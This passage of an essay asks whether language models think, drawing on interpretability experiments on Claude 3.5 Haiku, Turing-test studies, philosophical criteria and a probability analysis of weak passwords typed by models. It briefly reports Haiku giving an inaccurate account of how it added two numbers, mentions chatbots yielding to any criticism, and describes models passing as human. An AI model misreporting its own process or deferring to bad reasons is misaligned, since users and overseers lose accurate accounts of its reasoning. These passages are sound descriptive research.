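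Neel Nanda and colleagues found a more orderly method in a network they had trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The network first memorized its training examples, getting all of those right and most new sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it could also do new sums. By then it had learned to add numbers by placing them on a circle. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network then lost what it had memorized.

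This disproves the claim that such networks can only memorize answers and extend them with shortcuts. But this network, like the one that learned to follow chains of variables, learned only one small task.

### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a commercial chatbot's inner workings. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes a network hard to read, so they trained a more readable substitute to imitate part of Haiku. The substitute has 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. For each request, they drew a graph showing which features activated which others on the way to the answer. Each graph describes only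 the substitute, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the activity inside Haiku itself.

The researchers asked Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. Haiku might have memorized this answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph contained both a shortcut and a two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. Haiku named other state capitals when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, and gave answers that were not capitals when they suppressed the features for saying a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar question about Oakland, Haiku answered Sacramento.

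The word "Texas" appears in neither the request nor the answer, and changing that hidden step changed the answer as two-step reasoning predicts. If thinking means using information to reach a conclusion, this is a small example of thinking.

Poetry provided an example of planning. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. They had expected it to improvise until the last word and then pick one that rhymed. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the next line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

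Choosing an ending and then writing toward it is planning in the ordinary sense. Jahrens and Martinetz would not count the planned rhyme as a thought, because the text so far completely determines the network's state at the line break. This seems a reason to doubt their definition.

Haiku did a real calculation when it added 36 and 59, but it explained its method incorrectly. It used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is the method taught in school, but the graph showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text,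 and learned to do sums by a separate process.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no obvious sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. Haiku seems to work out the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which a memorized list of sums would not explain.

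Haiku also reuses features across languages. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found largely the same features active. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English request, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the proportion of features Haiku shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. This overlap is hard to explain if a model only tracks which words tend to follow which, since the three languages use different words and Chinese uses a different script.

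Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples from among their successes, so they are not a fair sample of what Haiku does. They estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the requests they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The substitute also leaves out how the network selects which earlier tokens to draw on. They therefore present their results as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common those mechanisms are.

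One good counterexample refutes the claim that language models only ever string likely words together. But it doesn't show that a model works anything out when it responds to a particular request, such as one for a password.

### Planning in other models

In 2026, researchers tested whether other models also plan their rhymes and got mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans a word only if its internal representation of that word causes it to write both the word itself and earlier words that prepare for it. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but that alone wouldn't meet the standard, because the model can write "is" without representing the capital. A probe could also predict the next numbers from a model that only ever counts 0,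 2, 4, 6, even though the model has nothing to plan.

Researchers studied five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if "accountant" will follow, so the model has to look ahead. The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making those features five times as strong greatly improved its answers. By the researchers' definition, the largest model was planning, although only about one word ahead.

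The same models did much less planning in poems. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair result for models that rhyme correctly only about 60% of the time at best. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words did, so although the models represented the sound needed at the end of the line, they mostly did not write toward it.

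In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) directly compared reading a model's internal numbers with changing them, using more than ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from these numbers at the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a simple count of common words did. In rhyming couplets they did far better, and the signal at the line break was stronger in larger models.

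They then replaced the numbers at the line break with numbers from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme, though that figure comes from only five pairs of poems and its margin of error runs from 48% to 78%. In every other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the change had almost no effect. Those models kept using the last word of the first line and made almost no use of the information the probes had found at the line break.

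Results from probes alone are therefore weak evidence of planning. The Austin and Sacramento experiment does not have this problem, because the researchers changed the hidden step and the answer changed with it. The Llama result also shows that a model can write rhymes without choosing them in advance, so a good couplet alone is not evidence of a plan.

All of these models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such a model takes steps that it doesn't write out, they must happen inside the network.

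Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of patterns inside Claude, called the J-space, each of which corresponds to a word. A pattern can be active when Claude is not writing that word. If a user asks Claude what it is thinking about, it can name what is in the J-space, and it can change the contents on request. It is worse at reporting the rest of its processing. This would fit the addition example if Haiku's two paths lay outside the part it can report. Bergmann (2026) explains in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that Anthropic claimed only an analogy with one prominent model of conscious thought. Many readers took the research as a claim that Claude is conscious.

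### From inner structure to belief

Cappelen and Dever are among those who say that even a well-tested internal mechanism might fall short of thought. Suppose that researchers find a part of a network that responds most strongly to pictures of dogs' snouts and call it a snout detector. The label comes from the researchers, but something about the network itself has to make that part stand for snouts. Similarly, if neurons arranged in the shape of Argentina fired whenever a person thought about Aristotle, this would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

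They also argue that searching inside the head can miss real reasoning. A speaker might put sentences together from quick habits that follow the rules of grammar only because other people corrected them over the years. The speaker would be following the rules, but a brain scan taken mid-sentence would show only the habits.

The Argentina example is a good warning against trusting labels, but it is less convincing as an objection to the Texas experiment. The researchers predicted that Haiku would name California's capital if they replaced Texas with California, and it did, so the label "Texas" describes what the features do. The label "Argentina" describes only what the neurons look like, and nobody would expect a pattern in the shape of Brazil to make a person think of a Brazilian philosopher.

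*Against Coercion* takes the functionalist view that a physical state is a belief or a plan because of the role it plays. On this view, the experiments are direct evidence that models think, although the paper adds that researchers still have to find out how similar their thinking is to human thought. Someone who thinks a mental state needs more than the right role can accept all the experimental results and still reject the conclusion.

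A feature also differs from a belief. A feature for Texas is like a single word, while a belief is more like a whole sentence that the believer takes to be true. Someone can also hope or doubt that the same sentence is true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for methods that would identify a system's beliefs and goals in this fuller sense, because these predict and explain its actions.

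Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. On some theories, a system has beliefs if beliefs best explain its behavior, and on others it needs internal states that play the right role. Either way, the system has to act with some consistency, but a small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

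They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one agent wants to write a poem on Monday and another wants to win at chess on Tuesday. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and changes what it says without changing what it believes. The first reply fits a model that plays a whole game of chess well. The second is harder to test, because almost anything a chatbot writes could be an attempt to please someone.

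Agents give the best evidence of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large job into smaller ones, write the code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it. But they also note that the user sets the agent's goals, that the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and that its training and instructions may push it toward conflicting behavior.

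The first two of these points are fairly weak. An employee's tasks also come from someone else, and a person with severe amnesia still wants and believes things. The third is more serious, because a system whose behavior depends on whichever influence is strongest may have no settled goals of its own. But reaching a conclusion doesn't require settled goals, since a person who can't decide what they want from life can still work out the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

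## What a machine would have to do to count as thinking

Working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas counts as thinking by some standards but not by others, and people who argue about chatbots rarely say which standard they are using. Since 1950, philosophers and computer scientists have variously proposed that a thinking machine must talk as a person would, produce its answers by the right kind of process, behave as if it had beliefs, combine its ideas freely, or change course when given a good reason.

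### Passing for a person

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing replaced the question with a game because answering it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another, and they communicate only by typing. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, points out that the often-quoted pass mark of fooling 30% of interrogators after five minutes comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

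In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks the player to add 34957 to 70764. After about 30 seconds the player answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing may not have intended the error, but later in the paper he says a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

Turing saw that a machine might fail the test because it thinks in a way quite unlike a person's. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passes. On this view, passing is evidence of thinking, but failing is only weak evidence against it. Professor Geoffrey Jefferson objected that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people usually adopt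 "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also compared the game to an oral exam, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a sonnet's author why "a winter's day" would not do in place of "a summer's day", and follows up each answer with a harder question.

Language models can now pass a common version of the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research site. An interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The AI would win half the games if interrogators were guessing. After 1,023 games, the researchers ran a second experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games.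 GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

| System | Instructions | Games won, 5 minutes | Games won, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | not tested |

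The basic instructions told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to pass for human. The persona instructions added that it should play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. The commenter jonas21 had noticed something similar with passwords, where the words "using Python" led Claude to use an ability it already had.

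Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed the 1950 instructions more closely, with no time limit and with a man imitating a woman as the benchmark. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but that seems doubtful. Their games against the model averaged 14 minutes, about as long as the games that GPT-5 won, and their own analysis found no significant effect of duration. A likelier explanation seems to be that they used an older model and told it to answer in formal language.

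It is less clear whether passing the Turing test is evidence of thinking. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the better signs that a player was human. Some interrogators picked ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. GPT-4o, which can write working programs, did no better than ELIZA, which matches keywords to stock replies. A test that cannot distinguish the two is a poor measure of thinking. Jones and Bergen suggest that it measures how humanlike a system seems.

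Success also depends on the judge. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of written answers about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. They measured performance with d′, which is 0 for someone who is guessing. People asked to pick out the AI's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 but only 0.77 against GPT-5. When GPT-5 did the same task, it scored 2.09. People also missed many differences that a simple statistical program could detect. Using features such as punctuation and typing errors, the program told GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 93% accuracy.

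Speech makes it harder for machines to pass as human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real English speakers to be human 87% of the time and the best speech system to be human 38% of the time. But Turing chose typed messages to keep voices from affecting the result, so a robotic accent is not evidence against thought. His oral exam is a better guide to whether a machine thinks than his imitation game, because an examiner who keeps asking why is testing understanding, and the student doesn't have to pretend to be anyone.

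### Asking the public

Researchers have since run the kind of poll that he dismissed, though mostly about consciousness. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, asked 300 US residents how capable ChatGPT is of having experiences. Respondents answered on a 100-point scale from "clearly not an experiencer" to "clearly an experiencer", and 67% chose something above the lowest point.

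More recent publications report much lower figures. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, describes surveys of 3,500 US adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five said some existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 838 US adults in 2024 how likely it was that an AI with subjective experience would exist by the end of that year. The median answer was 5%, compared with 1% among 582 AI researchers.

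These results may be consistent. Someone who puts the chance of machine experience at 5% would probably choose a point slightly above the bottom of a 100-point scale, and so be counted in the 67%. The same person would answer no when asked whether any AI is sentient today. A headline that two thirds of Americans think ChatGPT is conscious would therefore misreport the survey. None of the three questions is about reasoning, and someone could easily believe that a chatbot can reason while answering no to all three. The surveys that *Against Coercion* cites, in which most people credited models with knowledge and planning, are more relevant to whether models think.

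Polls can show how people use a word. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them. The Hacker News thread suggests that this still hasn't happened. But even if nearly everyone came to say that chatbots think, that would not reveal anything new about how chatbots produce their answers. Whales would still breathe air if most people called them fish. Public opinion has more weight when the question is about usage, such as whether planning a rhyme one line ahead counts as "thinking".

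### The right process inside

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass any conversation test just by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and sends the next line. After the judge's second message, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

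The example supports a view that Block calls psychologism. On this view, whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation though only one is intelligent.

Many critics object that nobody could build the machine. A typical conversation in the 15-minute Turing test had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the judge. If the judge had just 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, the machine would need replies for 1,000^11, or 10^33, possible histories. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers would have only one for every 10^21 of those histories.

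Block answers that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly. That is fair, because one possible counterexample refutes a definition. But conversation can still be useful evidence of intelligence. If no machine of realistic size could look up all its answers, then one that answers well across many unexpected topics must be doing something else.

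Language models memorize some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner note that the models' capacity to memorize is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data, so they are not look-up machines in Block's sense. A skeptic can still make the weaker claim that they only blend examples similar to ones they have seen.

Philosophers disagree about which processes count as thinking. Millière and Buckner describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between steps that depend on particular content and steps that work with any content. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on having learned that phrase. The rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" works for any P and Q. Some philosophers count only the second kind of step as inference, and also require the system to have internal sentence-like representations. Buckner has defended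 a less demanding standard, under which an animal can reason by comparing cases or using a mental map, as long as its method carries over to new situations.

By that lower standard, the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings are good evidence of reasoning, since the same route from city to state to capital worked for both Dallas and Oakland. The higher standard is harder to apply. Millière and Buckner report that models can form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, but that their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false. Similarly, people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, so requiring that an argument's content never interfere would rule out human reasoning too.

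### Explaining behavior by beliefs

Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to start by looking for a special inner process. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. You could calculate the movements of its electrical charges, which would take far too long. You could study the program and assume that it works as designed. Or you could assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and ask which move would be best. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behavior we can predict this way, reliably and in great detail, really has beliefs and desires.

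This standard may seem far too generous, since even a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is too cold. Dennett replied that such talk adds almost nothing to a description of the switch, whereas with people it reveals patterns that a purely physical description would miss. If a shopper promises to bring home milk, anyone can predict that milk will arrive. Someone who could track every particle in the shopper's body but had no idea of promises would need enormous labor to make the same prediction, and would not see what this trip had in common with other trips to buy milk.

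Goldstein and Levinstein find their best evidence that the intentional stance works for language models in games, where models sometimes act as though they are following rich plans. They consider the data suggestive but not decisive, and worry that small changes in wording can alter a model's behavior. The password case gives a mixed result. Someone who assumed that Claude wanted to give a strong password and knew how to use Python would have predicted the wrong response to the short request, while someone who knew about uneven token probabilities would have done better. Dennett warned in a 2023 article, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, that people find it almost impossible not to adopt the stance toward anything that talks sensibly, so the ease of adopting it doesn't show that it improves their predictions.

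Donald Davidson set stricter requirements in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). He argued that no one can have just one belief. A dog may bark up an oak because it saw a cat run that way. To believe that the cat is in the tree, the dog would also need many beliefs about what cats and trees are like, and Davidson saw no good grounds for crediting it with those. He also held that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. Someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket and finds none may be surprised, and Davidson thought surprise requires noticing the contrast between what they believed and what is true. He thought only creatures with language could grasp that contrast.

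People usually object that the standard excludes animals and babies. A toddler who looks for a toy in the wrong box seems to have a false belief well before she can talk about false beliefs. Davidson accepted that his view denies thoughts to creatures without language, but he allowed that we may still describe them as if they had thoughts, because we have no better way to explain what they do. Many readers see this exclusion as a reason to reject his requirement. The requirement might still describe one kind of thinking, in which people examine and correct their own opinions.

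Language models have the language that Davidson required, and they readily write that they were wrong. The connections between their supposed beliefs are less certain. Millière and Buckner describe a study that trained probes to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. A system that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, so this result suggests that models lack such connections. But the probes may have learned to recognize something else, such as simple positive sentences.

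In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson also objected that an interrogator in the imitation game, who sees only typed words, cannot find out what the player means by them, because that takes some knowledge of how the words connect with things in the world. An agent that writes and runs code provides slightly more evidence, since an observer can compare what it writes about the code with what it does.

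### Thoughts that can be recombined

Anyone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is hungry can also think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tall. Gareth Evans turned this observation into a requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). A thinker who can think that one thing has a certain property and that another thing has a different property must also be able to think of each thing as having the other's property. Without this ability, Evans argued, the thinker does not have separate ideas of Anna and of being tall. A parrot trained to squawk "Anna is tall" whenever Anna comes in would not meet the requirement.

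Some combinations make little sense, such as the thought that the number seven is hungry, so Evans limited the requirement to properties of a suitable kind. A more serious worry is that people have gaps too. Many children can recite "seven eights are fifty-six" but hesitate over eight sevens. A defender can reply that such a child has memorized a string of words, and that the constraint is meant to detect exactly this.

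Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related point about actual minds in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this systematicity. They explained it by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts by rules. They argued that a neural network either lacks systematicity and is a bad model of the mind, or has it because it carries out a rule-based system of the traditional kind, in which case the network is only a detail of the hardware.

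Researchers have tested the first half of the dilemma on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For example, they train a network on sentences that use a word only as a subject, then test it with that word as an object. Millière and Buckner report nearly perfect results when familiar words appear in familiar structures. The networks at first failed almost completely when the test sentences had new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Researchers later traced part of the failure to quirks in how the test represented meanings, and removing these improved performance a good deal. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small invented languages in turn. It then learned new ones from a few examples as accurately as people did, and made similar mistakes. Critics replied that it still failed when a task needed more repetitions than it had seen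 in training.

Models have difficulty reversing an "A is B" statement from their training. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who reported the problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), also found that models can reverse the statement when it appears in the conversation. So models can combine the ideas, but have trouble recalling the fact when they start from B, much as a person who knows the alphabet may be unable to recite it backward. The difficulty looks like a direct violation of the generality constraint, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ideas.

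The second half of the dilemma matters less here, because a network that turned out to follow traditional rules would still meet the requirement for thinking, though it might be an uninteresting theory of the brain.

### Responding to reasons

On a view popular among philosophers of action, sensitivity to good reasons separates a thinker from a mechanism that merely reacts. For example, a person who learns that a bridge is closed takes another road, but ignores a rumor that the bridge is unlucky. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out a detailed version of this view in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), though their subject was when people are responsible for what they do. They separated receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons, from reactivity, the ability to act on them. A smoker who agrees that smoking is deadly but lights another cigarette is receptive without being reactive.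 The same would be true of a model that explains why typed passwords are weak and then types one.

Some philosophers set a higher standard. Paul Boghossian, whose account Millière and Buckner discuss, holds that a person makes an inference only by taking the premises to support the conclusion. Critics say that this rules out animals and much unconscious human thought. The account also risks a regress that Lewis Carroll described in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third, that the first two imply the conclusion. The tortoise then demands a fourth, that the first three imply it, and so on forever. If taking premises to support a conclusion itself requires an inference, nobody could ever finish reasoning. Boghossian's defenders therefore have to explain how a person can do this without making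 a further inference.

The weaker version invites the opposite complaint, that it lets in almost anything. A program that runs a secure generator whenever the word "weak" appears would change its behavior after a good explanation, without responding to the explanation at all. Chatbots also tend to agree with users, so one might switch methods after any criticism. A single correction can't rule this out, but comparing good and bad reasons can:

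R = P(change | good reason) − P(change | bad reason)

Here P is the proportion of conversations in which the model changes its method. In half of them, the model has typed a password itself, and the user correctly explains that models favor certain characters. In the other half, it has used a secure generator, and the user wrongly claims that the result is predictable because it contains a 7. Suppose one model changes its method in 95% of the first group and 90% of the second. Its score is 0.05, and it is mostly giving in to criticism. Another model changes its method in 95% of the first group and 10% of the second. Its score is 0.85, which would be good evidence that its decision depended on the reason it was given. The evidence would be stronger if the result held with different wordings and new tasks, such as choosing people at random for a medical trial.

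People learn from others what counts as a good reason, so the second model could still count as thinking even if it learned which criticisms to accept only from its training text. That depends on whether the learning carries over to cases that nobody has shown it.

With an agent, it may also be unclear which part of the system responds to the user. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the software that carries out the model's commands. The harness runs the password generator only when the model commands it to, so if anything in the system responds to the user's explanation, it is the model.

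### One corrected password

Suppose a user asks for a random password and the model types one. The user explains that passwords typed by models follow guessable patterns. The model agrees, runs a secure generator and returns the result. Each criterion picks out something different in this exchange:

| Criterion | What counts in the model's favor | What remains to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | It follows the explanation and answers sensibly. | Whether a judge would take it for a person. A secure password produced in a second might give it away. |
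| Inner process | It is unlikely to have stored this exact conversation. | Whether it worked out that a generator would help, or the complaint set off a familiar routine. |
| Intentional stance | A wish for a strong password and a new belief that typed ones are weak would predict the switch. | Whether such predictions keep working. The wish and a knowledge of Python would have predicted a generator at the start. |
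| Web of beliefs | It treats its first answer as a mistake. | Whether it also doubts other passwords that it typed earlier. |
| Recombination | It applies the idea of a guessable pattern to its own output. | Whether it can apply the same idea to lottery numbers or to another model's passwords. |
| Response to reasons | It changes its method after a good reason. | Whether a bad reason would have had the same effect. |

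## What the comparison with a random stranger shows

Written out in full, the password argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that can think would use a real source of randomness when someone asks it for a random password.
2. The language model does not use one.
3. Therefore the language model does not think.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Aix1's stranger shows that the first is false, because the stranger can think and still just makes up some characters. One such person disproves the premise because it covers everything that can think. The second premise also needs rewording. The software normally draws each token at random, but when a model types a password itself, it lacks a source that makes every character equally likely.

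A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose someone argues that salmon are not mammals because all mammals live on land and salmon do not. Dolphins disprove the claim that all mammals live on land, but salmon still aren't mammals. In the same way, the comparison with a stranger shows that the random-password argument is bad, but it doesn't settle whether language models think.

A defender of the password argument could narrow the first premise to say that anything that can think will use a secure password generator if it has one within reach and knows that made-up passwords are weak. Most strangers aren't counterexamples to this version, because they don't meet all the conditions. But one commenter on Schneier's post knew about password managers and still made passwords up. To allow for such cases, the premise would have to describe only what thinkers usually do. A weak password could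 then be evidence that a model doesn't think, but not proof.

### How much evidence a weak password provides

A stronger version of the argument compares two explanations for guessable passwords. A network that has learned what passwords look like will give high probabilities to typical-looking characters, so we would expect it to produce guessable passwords even if it didn't think. If we would not expect a thinker to produce them, then the better explanation is that the network produces text without thinking.

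Probability theory gives a way to weigh this:

odds after = odds before × P(weak | no thought) / P(weak | thought)

The odds here are the odds that the model does not think. P(weak | no thought) is the chance that a system without thought would give a weak password, and P(weak | thought) is the chance that a thinker would. Suppose someone starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and puts the first chance at 90%. If they put the second at only 5%, the ratio of the first to the second is 18, and they should become about 95% confident that the model does not think. If they then remember the stranger and decide that thinkers who answer off the top of their heads give weak passwords 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.125 and their confidence to about 53%. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the comparison can weaken the argument.

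The comparison with a stranger weakens this version of the argument but doesn't refute it. A critic can point out that the model gave a weak password even though a secure generator was available, or that it gave the same password in chat after chat, and thinkers might rarely fail in those ways. Similar answers can also have different causes. A student who guesses and a student who misreads the question may write down the same wrong number. The comparison shows that a thinker can produce a weak password, but it doesn't show that the model was thinking when it produced one.

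The stranger may not have thought much about their password either, especially if they just gave a pet's name and a year. A critic could say that neither password took any thought, but that only the stranger can think. That may be true, but the critic would then need evidence about the model other than its password.

### Matching the conditions

The chance that a thinker gives a weak password depends on which thinkers we picture and in what situation. Psychologists who study babies have a similar problem. Babies drop their toys without seeming to take gravity into account, but this could be because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects floating in the air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they did expect things to fall.

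Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that tests of machines should also distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone suggests that researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Psychologists already do the last when they reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money.

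One of Firestone's experiments gave people a machine's limits. Image-recognition networks confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, and one network labeled an arrangement of bars and swirls a crossword puzzle. A person would never call it that, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "bars and swirls". Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with the network's label and one or more others, such as "bagel" or "starfish". People then agreed with the network more often than chance.

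Matching the conditions reversed the result of one experiment comparing people with language models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had tested both on verbs in sentences with clauses nested inside them. In "The keys that the man beside the cabinets wants are rusty", for example, "wants" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". People did better than the models on the hardest sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences, as Millière and Rathkopf (2026) explain in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They report that when Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

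Testing under fair conditions can also confirm a difference. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language, because apes might fail to learn English only for lack of the right vocal tract. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. In a similar example from Firestone, nine image networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, and Firestone concludes that the difference is deep.

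### A laptop and some reading

By these standards, the comparison with a stranger is too favorable to the model, because the model in the Hacker News thread could write and run a program in seconds. Someone walking down the street has no laptop open and may not think of using their phone.

We could remove this difference by taking away the model's tools. We learn no more from a weak password made by a chatbot without tools than from the stranger's. The chatbot could still answer that it can't make a secure password and recommend a password manager, as a careful stranger might. That answer would be some evidence of thought, though the chatbot might only be repeating familiar advice.

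The other way to make the comparison is to give the stranger a laptop and choose someone who can program. Many such people would presumably run a command or open a password manager. An agent that types out a password instead of using a tool like these compares worse with them than with a passer-by, and its answer is stronger evidence that it did not think about its method.

The second difference is in what the two have read. Models train on an enormous amount of text, including plenty of advice about passwords, whereas a stranger may never have heard that made-up passwords are easy to guess. Someone who teaches computer security is a fairer comparison for a model, because a weak password from that person would show a failure to apply knowledge rather than ignorance. This makes the model's failure more informative than the stranger's, but specifically about whether the model uses what it has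 read when it acts. People also fail to act on what they know, so even a bad lapse of this kind is weak evidence that a system can't think at all.

Both changes lower the figure for thinkers in the formula. Suppose that security-minded programmers at their desks would type a weak password 30% of the time, instead of the stranger's 80%. The ratio rises from 1.125 to 3, and someone who started undecided should be 75% confident that the agent does not think. That would be real evidence, but 75% is much lower than the 95% that the argument seemed to offer at first. The evidence also wouldn't apply to a chatbot without tools.

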